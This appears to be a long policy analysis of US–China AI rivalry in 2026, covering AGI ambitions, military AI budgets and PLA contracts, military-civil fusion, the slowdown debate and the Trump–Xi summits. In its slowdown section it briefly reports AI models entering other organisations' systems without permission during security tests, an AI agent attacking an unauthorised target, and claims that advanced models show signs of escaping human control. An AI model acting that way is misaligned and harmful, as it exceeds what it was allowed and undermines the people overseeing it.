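The Jamestown Foundation's best argument is that Beijing can pursue both AGI and useful applications. Applications bring in money and public support, and research on more general systems makes better applications possible. If this is right, the government's interest in using AI in factories is not evidence that it doesn't care about AGI.

The article also lists many official efforts to develop general AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai started an AGI research programme that covered embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET report (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), likewise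 finds that China's leading state-funded institutes are pursuing routes to AGI other than large language models. Analysts who look only for a Chinese company like OpenAI could easily miss this work.

Some of the article's other evidence is less convincing. It acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in a 2018 speech, but says his remarks "presupposed" the ambition. It also quotes Xi as telling the Politburo in 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity", although the Chinese phrase, 占领先机, contains no word for "decisive". Later, the article translates the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand".

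Qian argues that many Chinese scientists want AGI but have a different idea of how to build it from leading American laboratories, which expect AI to become good enough at programming and research to build its own successor. Zhang Peng of Zhipu describes a model that learns from images as well as language, then plans what to do using a world model, a simulation of how its surroundings will respond. A machine with "hands and feet" carries out the plan, and the results go back into the model's training. Wu of Alibaba also thinks that AI will have to learn from the physical world, because text contains only what people have already expressed. Tencent and ByteDance have invested in world models.

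This loop would be slower than the American one, since a robot can't pick up a million cups as fast as a program can test a million lines of code. But it would suit China, which has many robot factories and not enough chips. One supporter of the approach, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at its AI session in April 2025. He believes AGI must be able to act in and adapt to the physical world. Qian nevertheless calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested but not yet convinced. She thinks the push is coming from scientists, who describe their research in the language of official programmes such as AI+.

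Some Chinese organisations are already doing what American laboratories would call early self-improvement. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said its system had discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither described its work as recursive self-improvement. As Qian says, they didn't need a theory of AGI, because automated programming is useful anyway. This weakens the first criterion of the test, since a company could get close to AGI without declaring it a goal.

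The most serious objection to the "no race" account is that Chinese restraint may result from the chip shortage. A company without enough chips to train the largest models has good reason to say that efficiency and applications matter more. Qian suspects that the shortage also encouraged theories of AGI in which computing power is less important. If the shortage does explain the restraint, China's priorities could change once it has enough chips.

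This explanation works better for the companies than for the government. Liang complained about the chip bans in 2024 and would presumably train bigger models if he could. But the government took only limited advantage of Trump's offer of H200 chips, which is hard to explain by a shortage alone.

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes on how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power if either country built AGI. China could benefit from AGI without having raced for it, by copying an American breakthrough or using it more widely. A later CNAS summary, *Sharper* (2026), says that the two countries are pursuing "dramatically different strategies" but describes both as bids for "global leadership".

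### What has changed since 2025

In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, because nothing clearly showed that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. The Skeptic still has the stronger case, but the evidence is now more mixed. In the Believer's favor, the Five-Year Plan names AGI as something to explore, companies are automating their own programming, and Kimi K3 showed that a Chinese developer could come close to the best American models. Beijing's caution about the H200 and most of the enormous increase in American spending also came after April 2025, and both support the Skeptic.

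In June 2026, Chan described the Chinese attitude as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". This fits the published evidence about the government, but it fits Liang, Zhang and Wu less well. People who correct the race story usually say that "China is not racing to AGI", but they too make the mistake of treating China as a single competitor.

It can also mislead people who take it to mean that China is not racing. *Full Stack*, a 2025 RAND report by Chan, Smith and colleagues, found that Chinese policymakers were not focused on winning a race to AGI, but also that China wants to be the global leader in AI by 2030. In the 2018 speech that the Jamestown Foundation cites, Xi called AI a way to win the initiative in global technological competition. Edelman rejects the race metaphor as too simple, but he thinks that racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where he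 sees it more as an excuse for policies that officials already wanted. Even Chan describes AI as "a contest between nations over global power and influence" in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, an explainer about Kimi K3.

The American government does not meet the four criteria especially well either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, its main rival, which a country determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to do.

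Stokes has said that American agencies, including the Defense Department, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI effort, up to military strikes on data centres. Officials deciding on such measures would need much better evidence than a line in a Five-Year Plan about exploring AGI.

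## Military AI, where the term arms race is meant literally

The American and Chinese armed forces are both buying AI, so the term "arms race" could be literal here. Strictly, though, an arms race requires each side to build up its weapons at least partly because of the other. The pace also matters, because armed forces replace old equipment even when tensions are low.

### American drones

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones. An opinion piece in Defense One (May 2026) calls it a "strategic counter to China" that was "limping along" by 2025 without steady funding. Late in 2025 the Pentagon folded it into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg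 Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

Much of the money would pay for things other than AI. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of the request. This includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defend against drones and $13.5 billion for "contested logistics" (supplying forces under attack). Only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the technology that lets drones work together.

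Most of the money may also never arrive. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that only $1 billion was in the regular budget. For the rest, the Pentagon was counting on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Defense One (2026) reported in June that the House Appropriations Committee had included the $1 billion in its bill, but that top Senate appropriators opposed using reconciliation. On 23 November, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for such a bill (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

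If Coons is right, DAWG's budget may grow about fourfold. The Senate committee wants to add money for drones to the regular budget, so American spending on them could still rise considerably. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an army conference in October that the Pentagon would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and later with millions. He also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up money depends on the same doubtful bill.

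### Chinese contracts

China publishes no comparable budget for military AI, so researchers study the contract notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes. For the CSET report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million.

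The PLA published 1,039 such notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent (the report gives 16 percent, which doesn't match its own figures). Their total value rose by 12.5 percent. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2024, so the PLA's published AI purchases grew faster than its budget, but not dramatically.

| Amount | What it covers | Status |
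|---|---|---|
| $225.9 million | DAWG, fiscal 2026 | Received |
| $54.6 billion | DAWG, fiscal 2027 | Requested, with $53.6 billion dependent on reconciliation |
| $1 billion | DAWG, fiscal 2027 | In the House committee's bill |
| $535.5 million | PLA contracts for AI, 2023 and 2024 | Awarded, counting only public notices with a price |

The American figure in this table is a request for drones, air defence and supplies, while the Chinese figure adds up the prices in some public contracts. Using them to claim that the United States outspends China on military AI a hundred to one would repeat Alexandr Wang's mistake in the other direction. The Chinese total excludes classified purchases, and nobody outside knows how large they are. It is also well below CSET's earlier floor of $1.6 billion a year, but that figure was an estimate of military AI spending rather than a sum of published prices,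 so the difference does not show that spending fell.

Both countries are therefore building up. Only the American request is clearly unusual in its pace, and Congress has not granted it.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese strategists call the kind of war they expect 智能化战争, usually translated as "intelligentized warfare". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the PLA as a move from mechanisation (machines) to informatisation (networks and data) and then to intelligentisation (AI and other new technologies). The PLA is still working on networks and data while it adds AI.

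PLA doctrine treats better information as the key to winning. Satellites, radars and other sensors collect data, and AI combines it to find weak points in the enemy's forces, such as a communications hub that many units depend on. Commanders then strike those points to paralyse the enemy without having to destroy every ship and aircraft. The PLA calls this approach "system destruction warfare".

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 public PLA requests for bids on AI-related work. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, or to generate and detect deepfakes. The PLA is especially interested in software that helps commanders make decisions, because it worries about weaknesses in its officer corps.

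Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. This looks more like experimentation than mass production. But an army would not advertise its most secret weapons, so their absence from the requests is only weak evidence that it isn't buying them. Outsiders also can't check the original documents, which are no longer online.

American plans have much in common with this. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises the strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and its plans for wider access to data and more computing power. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* promises "decision advantage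 over near-peer adversaries", an aim familiar to Chinese strategists.

### Who is responding to whom

Some of the PLA's requests are clearly responses to the United States. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines, and others for ways to counter American space systems. McFaul and colleagues write that Beijing considers AI essential to matching and then surpassing the American armed forces.

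American documents cite China in turn. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies record spending by citing the threat from four "increasingly aligned adversaries", with China first. Hegseth wrote in the strategy memo that "this transformation is a race" (Department of War, 2026). He added that the armed forces must build on their "lead over our adversaries" (quoted in GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

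The two armed forces are using AI mainly to counter each other's older weapons, not each other's AI. The PLA wants AI to help it find submarines, and it would want to find them even if the Pentagon had never bought an AI model. The Pentagon wanted Replicator's cheap drones because China has so many ships and missiles.

Both countries are also learning from other countries' wars. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop (2026) that the United States needed to take advantage of the "drone-on-drone type warfare" seen in Ukraine. The Senate committee also names Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries. In his memo, Hegseth attributes the race to the speed of commercial innovation in America's private sector, which would put pressure on the Pentagon whatever China did.

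CSET's research illustrates how an arms race can develop even if each side describes the other accurately. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA wants better sensors, and they recommend that Washington invest in ways to deceive those sensors. They add that the PLA's fast prototyping should motivate American officials to reform their own procurement. This advice is reasonable, but if the Pentagon follows it, the PLA will have new American equipment to counter.

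By the strict definition, there is an arms race in some equipment that uses AI, such as sensors, drones and the systems used to defeat them, but the evidence does not show one in AI as a whole.

### Military-civil fusion and the missing Chinese army

Western writers often cite China's policy of "military-civil fusion" to link a Chinese AI company to the Chinese army. The policy encourages companies to work for the army, but its existence does not show that a particular company does. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it a priority, hoping that the PLA would benefit from civilian technology and that defence contractors would face more competition.

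The contract data partly support the people who worry about it. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts and found that 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. However, they received only about a quarter of the money in contracts with a published price, while state-owned companies received more than three-fifths. Among the state-owned companies, the electronics group CETC won the most contracts, with 90.

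The study began with companies that had won PLA contracts, so it doesn't show what share of Chinese AI companies work for the PLA. It found thousands of bidders and attributes their interest to ordinary incentives such as subsidies, reputation and the chance of more profitable work later. A company that reports no state ownership may still have hidden links to the state. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the trend.

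News reports based on this study did not always keep these distinctions. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI", but a prominent example in the excerpt that OODA Loop reproduced under the same title is Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a state institution that won 14 AI-related defence contracts in two years. Defense One (2025) imagined a fishing crew using a Chinese company's drones to turn their boat into a spy ship, then noted that the PLA still buys mainly from large state-owned companies and research institutions.

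If policymakers in Washington believed that every Chinese AI company served the army, they would have little reason to choose among them when imposing sanctions. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, told the Journal that there was "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy" (quoted in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*). He and his co-authors want controls that hinder the PLA and leave harmless research alone.

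The Pentagon also wants civilian technology. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* discusses its plan to put commercial language models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Few Americans would conclude from this that every AI company in California is part of the military. A Chinese military contract for a Chinese model is the same kind of evidence about China's AI companies, although the two governments differ in how much pressure they can put on a company that refuses.

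Chinese official outlets have the opposite fault. Zhou Li's essay, for example, discussed American military AI but not the PLA's. Part of the imbalance is innocent, since American forces have fought recently and China has not fought a major war since 1979. But the PLA had publicly asked companies for targeting software in 2023 and 2024, so writers had public information about its military AI to draw on.

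*Global Times* praised the speech-recognition company iFlytek's assistant for doctors, but the paper's readers would not hear about the company's links to a military supplier. iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary, won 20 PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for speech translation and another for a decision-support system. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but McFaul and colleagues found that iFlytek executives were among the new owners. A typical American report on military-civil fusion might describe these links without mentioning the medical assistant.

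### An engine or a weapon

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later worked on policy for autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, argued in 2018 that AI is an enabler, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. CSET made a similar point two years later about headlines such as the Wall Street Journal's "The New Arms Race in AI", arguing that the arms-race story "obscures more than it reveals about which applications deserve priority". For example, a general told that China is ahead in AI would not know whether the concern is submarines, translation or warehouse logistics.

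The PLA's purchases fit this description, since they include virtual-reality equipment, logistics software and factory robots as well as drones. Calling all of that an arms race would be odd, like counting an army's lorries and electric lights as weapons.

Horowitz's argument is about AI as a general-purpose technology, so it does not rule out a race to build weapons that use it. Combustion engines also made tanks and bombers possible, and countries raced to build those. In some ways, a general-purpose technology makes such a race harder to control. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence, disagree about who was stronger, and both expect to win a war.

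### Humans in military decisions

When Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, and it was narrow, because AI could still influence the decision by interpreting radar data or advising a president. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and suggest that automation might tempt a weaker country that feared falling further behind.

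After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding. He told CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and did not want AI to be autonomous "for major military actions". The first commitment is stricter, because it would rule out an autonomous drone that picks out and attacks a single lorry, which the second might allow. Later in the interview he used the weaker version, saying that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne.

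News reports changed the meaning further. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) replaced "involved" with "in charge" in its headline. A person who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes is involved, but hardly in charge. The article also has a more careful title, which notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses even vaguer wording, reporting that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control.

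Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, which may itself have little effect on that competition. An officer could order a thousand drones to attack and let software choose the targets, and a human would still have launched the operation. The decision-support systems that the PLA wants also allow a human to give the order.

Those systems may be a more useful subject for negotiation. Probasco and colleagues think binding commitments are unlikely, but talks could produce minimum technical standards for decision-support software and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They are particularly concerned about the PLA's plans to use AI to analyse world events from huge amounts of public information, because diplomats would no longer know how the other side would interpret their signals. The information used to predict American behaviour would presumably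 include many news articles about an AI arms race.

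## How both countries covered the 2026 slowdown debate and leaders' talks

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies asked for slower development because of the danger that an AI model could escape human control. Two weeks later Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington. Much of what officials and journalists wrote about both events still presented AI as a race between the two countries, though a danger to Americans and Chinese alike should leave less room for that story.

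### Amodei's essay and Trump's reply

The idea of a slowdown was already in the news that summer. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require deliberately slower development, according to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026). On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission in four cases during security tests.

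Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman and Elon Musk supported him. One of Amodei's ideas was to place independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to their models, records and internal messages. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe these evaluators as the most obvious way to check that everyone is keeping to an agreed pace.

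According to Sheehan and Zhuang, Amodei also warned that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, allowed. He wanted Washington to end sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad and distillation of American models.

In this argument, a lead gives American companies time to work on safety. If Chinese developers are six months behind, American companies can delay their own progress by six months before the Chinese catch up, and tighter chip controls might add a few more months. Shakeel Hashim had argued much the same in July, after the release of Kimi K3. The proposal to slow down therefore still assumes a race, and the size of the lead limits how much American companies can slow down. Nobody knew what that limit was, since estimates of the gap in 2026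 ranged from two months to about six.

Trump answered the next day. According to Chen's article in *Global Times*, which relied on Reuters, he compared AI's critics to "very negative forces". When reporters asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he said the United States was "leading China in AI" and he wanted to keep it that way. He did favour "guardrails". He also telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called AI alarmism a "hoax". Vice-President JD Vance called the demands for regulation a "Trojan horse".

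When asked about the danger of AI, Trump talked about where the two countries stood in the race, but being ahead does not make a model easier to control. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a better argument, that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium. If only one country stops, the other may build equally dangerous models a few months later.

In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson sets out the full version of this reasoning, which he says is common in conversations about AI safety. The argument is that America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. This relies on a factual claim, that China won't slow down, which Thompson often heard from people in the AI industry who began, "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…"

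### What Chinese officials and newspapers objected to

On Monday 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan objected that the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as White House policy. The essay was an odd choice of evidence, since Trump had dismissed the slowdown the day before, although the chip controls Amodei wanted to tighten are American policy.

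The headline of Stan's own article contains a similar substitution. It attributes the phrase "Cold War script" to "Beijing", but the phrase came from a *Global Times* commentary that circulated on WeChat. *Global Times* is more combative than the Foreign Ministry, and a reader who saw only the headline would think the government had used the phrase.

*Global Times* also interviewed three researchers. One, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, pointed out that Amodei accepts that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models in the meantime. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Both points are fair reasons to doubt Amodei's motives and his plan's prospects, but neither is evidence about whether the models are dangerous.

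Two days later the paper went further in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, where Chinese experts argue that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who oppose one share the aim of containing China. The experts are right that Amodei, Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all wanted the United States to stay ahead. But Amodei and Johnson had a significant disagreement about whether companies should develop their next models at full speed. The theory also cannot be refuted, because its supporters can interpret both support for a slowdown and opposition to it as containment.

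Other articles in the Chinese official press took the danger more seriously. Chen's article describes Anthropic's four incidents and reports that OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. One of its subheadings is "A 'winner' cannot escape safety risks". In *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), a column in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhou Shuchun wrote that fears of AI outpacing human control were "not entirely unfounded". Zhou cited an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which an AI agent attacked an unauthorised target, and added that a Chinese company had helped to resolve it.

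These examples of dangerous AI all come from American companies, partly because those companies have the most capable models and publish reports about their failures. But readers who read only these articles on the subject could conclude that Americans create the danger and Chinese engineers help contain it.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published one of his own in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration of China. His ministry is responsible for foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. A Chinese summary on the finance site JRJ gives his six risks in this order:

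1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes it much easier to find software flaws and carry out cyberattacks on vital infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries use blacklists and technology controls to hold others back.
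5. Biased or opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility for automated decisions strain society, and the law lags behind.
6. AI changes the way armies fight.

Chen does not list human extinction, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). She described his main concern as social stability, which is milder than what he wrote. He named threats to China's political, institutional and ideological security, which in practice means Communist Party rule.

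Chen's job is to protect the Party from subversion and spies, and he listed subversion first and spies third. The science minister might well have written a different list, so Chen's doesn't show that China's leaders consider deepfakes more dangerous than extinction.

Chen's warning also presents AI as a competition. In the opening, he calls it "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). In the section on war, he argues that whoever has the algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. He also puts export blacklists next to hacking, treating a rival government's policy as one of the technology's risks.

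Chinese and foreign editors presented the essay differently. The business magazine Caixin gave it a neutral headline, as did China Daily in its English-language report, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), written for American readers, covers the essay together with the Foreign Ministry's reply to Amodei.

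| Source | Headline |
|---|---|
| Caixin (in Chinese) | State Security Minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance |
| JRJ (in Chinese) | China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks and challenges |
| China Daily | Minister calls for AI risk control system |
| Rao, for Semafor | Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development |
| The Straits Times | AI Armageddon looks different from China |

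None of the three headlines from mainland China mentions the United States or a slowdown. Semafor's headline presents Chen's essay as one side of an exchange between two governments. But American executives made the calls to slow down, and the American president had just rejected them, so "US calls" is as misleading as the commerce ministry's "the US".

*China Daily*'s report is faithful to most of the essay, including the threat to "political, institutional and ideological security". But it leaves out some of the Chinese original's references to the United States: Chen's description of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking had entered a new stage, and his mention of the military use of AI in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran. The editors may have been avoiding offence, since the report appeared about a week before Xi's state visit, or they may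 have run out of space.

*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's Great Fear of AI") (Puel, 2026), published by the French magazine Le Grand Continent, has a summary line that describes the race for AI in China as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. The line describes Chen's first risk well. It also still frames AI as a race, and presents Chinese worries about safety as a feature of the competitor's political system.

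### Scepticism or rejection

In mid-September, most people following the exchange could reasonably think that China had refused to slow down. Scott Singer of Carnegie said on 15 September that Beijing "has rejected the idea of slowing down". He added that this probably reflected relations with Washington and might change once Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

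Two months later, Sheehan and Zhuang reached a more qualified conclusion after examining the official statements, coverage in Chinese technology and business media, and their own conversations with people who work on AI policy in China. Much of the media coverage was factual and reported what each American executive had said and what the different camps believed. Many of the sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that his plan was feasible. But some influential people in Chinese AI policy said in these conversations that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced models and interested in a slowdown as one possible response.

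They found that China's technical and policy community was "in no way embracing pacing", and that much of it was sceptical but had not rejected the idea. They saw a similar mix of views in the United States.

They say the official response was harsh because Amodei had combined a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, and the Party will always answer such an attack. The events of the summer support this. When Altman and the employees called for a slowdown in June and July, Chinese media reported it, but the government issued no statement. However, Amodei's essay was also more detailed and caused a much bigger argument in Washington, so his remarks about China may not be the only reason officials responded.

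Outsiders can't check the evidence from conversations, and Chinese experts who talk to an American think tank may be keener on cooperation than their colleagues. But what Chinese experts publish after a Foreign Ministry statement reveals little about their private opinions, so conversations may be the best evidence available.

On 2 December Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, gave a much firmer answer at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," Gao said, and China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) cites the remark from the *South China Morning Post*. The word "reject" fairly describes Gao's position, but Gao also wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy, which is close to Trump's preference for guardrails without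 a slowdown.

The third step in Thompson's argument, that China won't slow down, is therefore uncertain. Chinese officials mostly attacked the way Amodei talked about their country. The White House gave the clearest refusal to consider the slowdown itself.

### Two summits and their headlines

Xi arrived in Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the results of the summit. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes its main points on AI. The governments had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". The White House did not define an incident. In talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for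 incidents that threatened national security.

The two governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, so the word "established" makes the dialogue seem newer than it was. The incident channel was a more concrete step than the dialogue.

Both governments announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. The White House had also announced a shared term, "super intelligence", but Chinese official writers kept using the ordinary term for AI, 人工智能, which appears throughout a November essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* and a December *People's Daily* article. Perhaps Xi's officials accepted Trump's term only for dealings with Washington. Either way, an American reading about the "SI Dialogue" might imagine negotiations over machines far cleverer than people, while a Chinese reader would expect talks about AI of every kind.

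The two governments also want different things from talks about AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Xi had spent July promoting global governance, with an important role for the new AI organisation in Shanghai. A two-country channel suits Kratsios because it isn't global, and Xi can present it as a first step towards wider rules.

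American headlines about the agreement mostly left out the race. CBS News wrote that Trump and Xi had agreed "to set up AI safety channel", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions only "tensions". Two days earlier, as the visit began, the New York Times had started a headline with "In A.I. Race". Three headlines can't establish a pattern, but an agreement would plausibly push the race out of the headlines for a day or so.

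In the body of the Axios article, Berkowitz returned to the race, writing under "Why it matters" that Trump had said the main thing in the AI race was beating China, "but the pact acknowledges that they're serious competition, too". An incident channel could just as easily be an acknowledgement that either country might have an accident. Berkowitz also reported that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which is also Xiao Qian's model for one.

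CBS News reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. Whether the summit helps prevent escalation is a more useful measure of it than who gained from it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and news outlets emphasized different aspects of the meeting. Xinhua's English headline described Xi as "calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations" and did not mention AI. Ng's report described both the leaders' "closeness" and lingering disputes over trade and technology. AsiaOne led with Bessent's account of an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. EconoTimes contrasted the leaders' positions on AI in its headline, "Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination".

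The two halves of the EconoTimes headline are about different proposals. Trump was refusing rules for the whole world, while Xi was asking for coordination between two governments. Kratsios had already accepted such coordination and refused global rules in September. A reader of the headline could easily think Trump had turned down Xi's proposal.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Qiushi published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, signed Qing Yuan (青原), probably a pen name. One sentence goes well beyond anything in Chen Yixin's list. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束的迹象). Qing Yuan also warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), in which AI improves itself faster and faster, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect. This could even create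 major risks "threatening human survival" (威胁人类生存).

Qing Yuan's Chinese wording is cautious about the outcome, using "might" (有可能) for the unexpected goals and "might even" (甚至可能) for the threat to survival. But the essay presents the signs of escape as already observed. The sentence begins with "more alarming still" (更令人警惕的是) and comes after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, so Qing Yuan apparently considers this danger the gravest of them.

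The rest of the essay is mostly about other subjects. Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan writes that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models and receive 91 percent of the industry's venture investment, and complains that poorer countries have little say in the rules. Qing Yuan also argues that existing governance is too slow and fragmented, and that rivalry between states is destroying trust.

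Qing Yuan blames this last problem on "individual countries" (个别国家), accusing them of introducing round after round of export controls, splitting the global supply chain, bypassing the United Nations to form exclusive clubs and trying to impose a single set of values. The essay does not name the United States here, but few readers would think of any other country. Qing Yuan argues that this behaviour has made it hard for the great powers to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together, and so uses the shared danger as another argument against American policy.

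Qing Yuan's remedies are surprisingly mild for a threat to human survival. They include better tools for detecting risks, flexible rules, "red lines", and computing power and training for poorer countries. Qing Yuan also recommends that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. That is sensible when trust is low, but it leaves the most dangerous subject until last.

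Qing Yuan does not suggest slowing AI down either. The essay describes technology advancing faster than governance, which is also Amodei's complaint, and proposes speeding up governance. This is consistent with how Xi talks about AI. In a July commentary on his Shanghai speech, Xinhua quoted him comparing AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and saying it should run both fast and steadily. Qing Yuan's last paragraph uses the same comparison.

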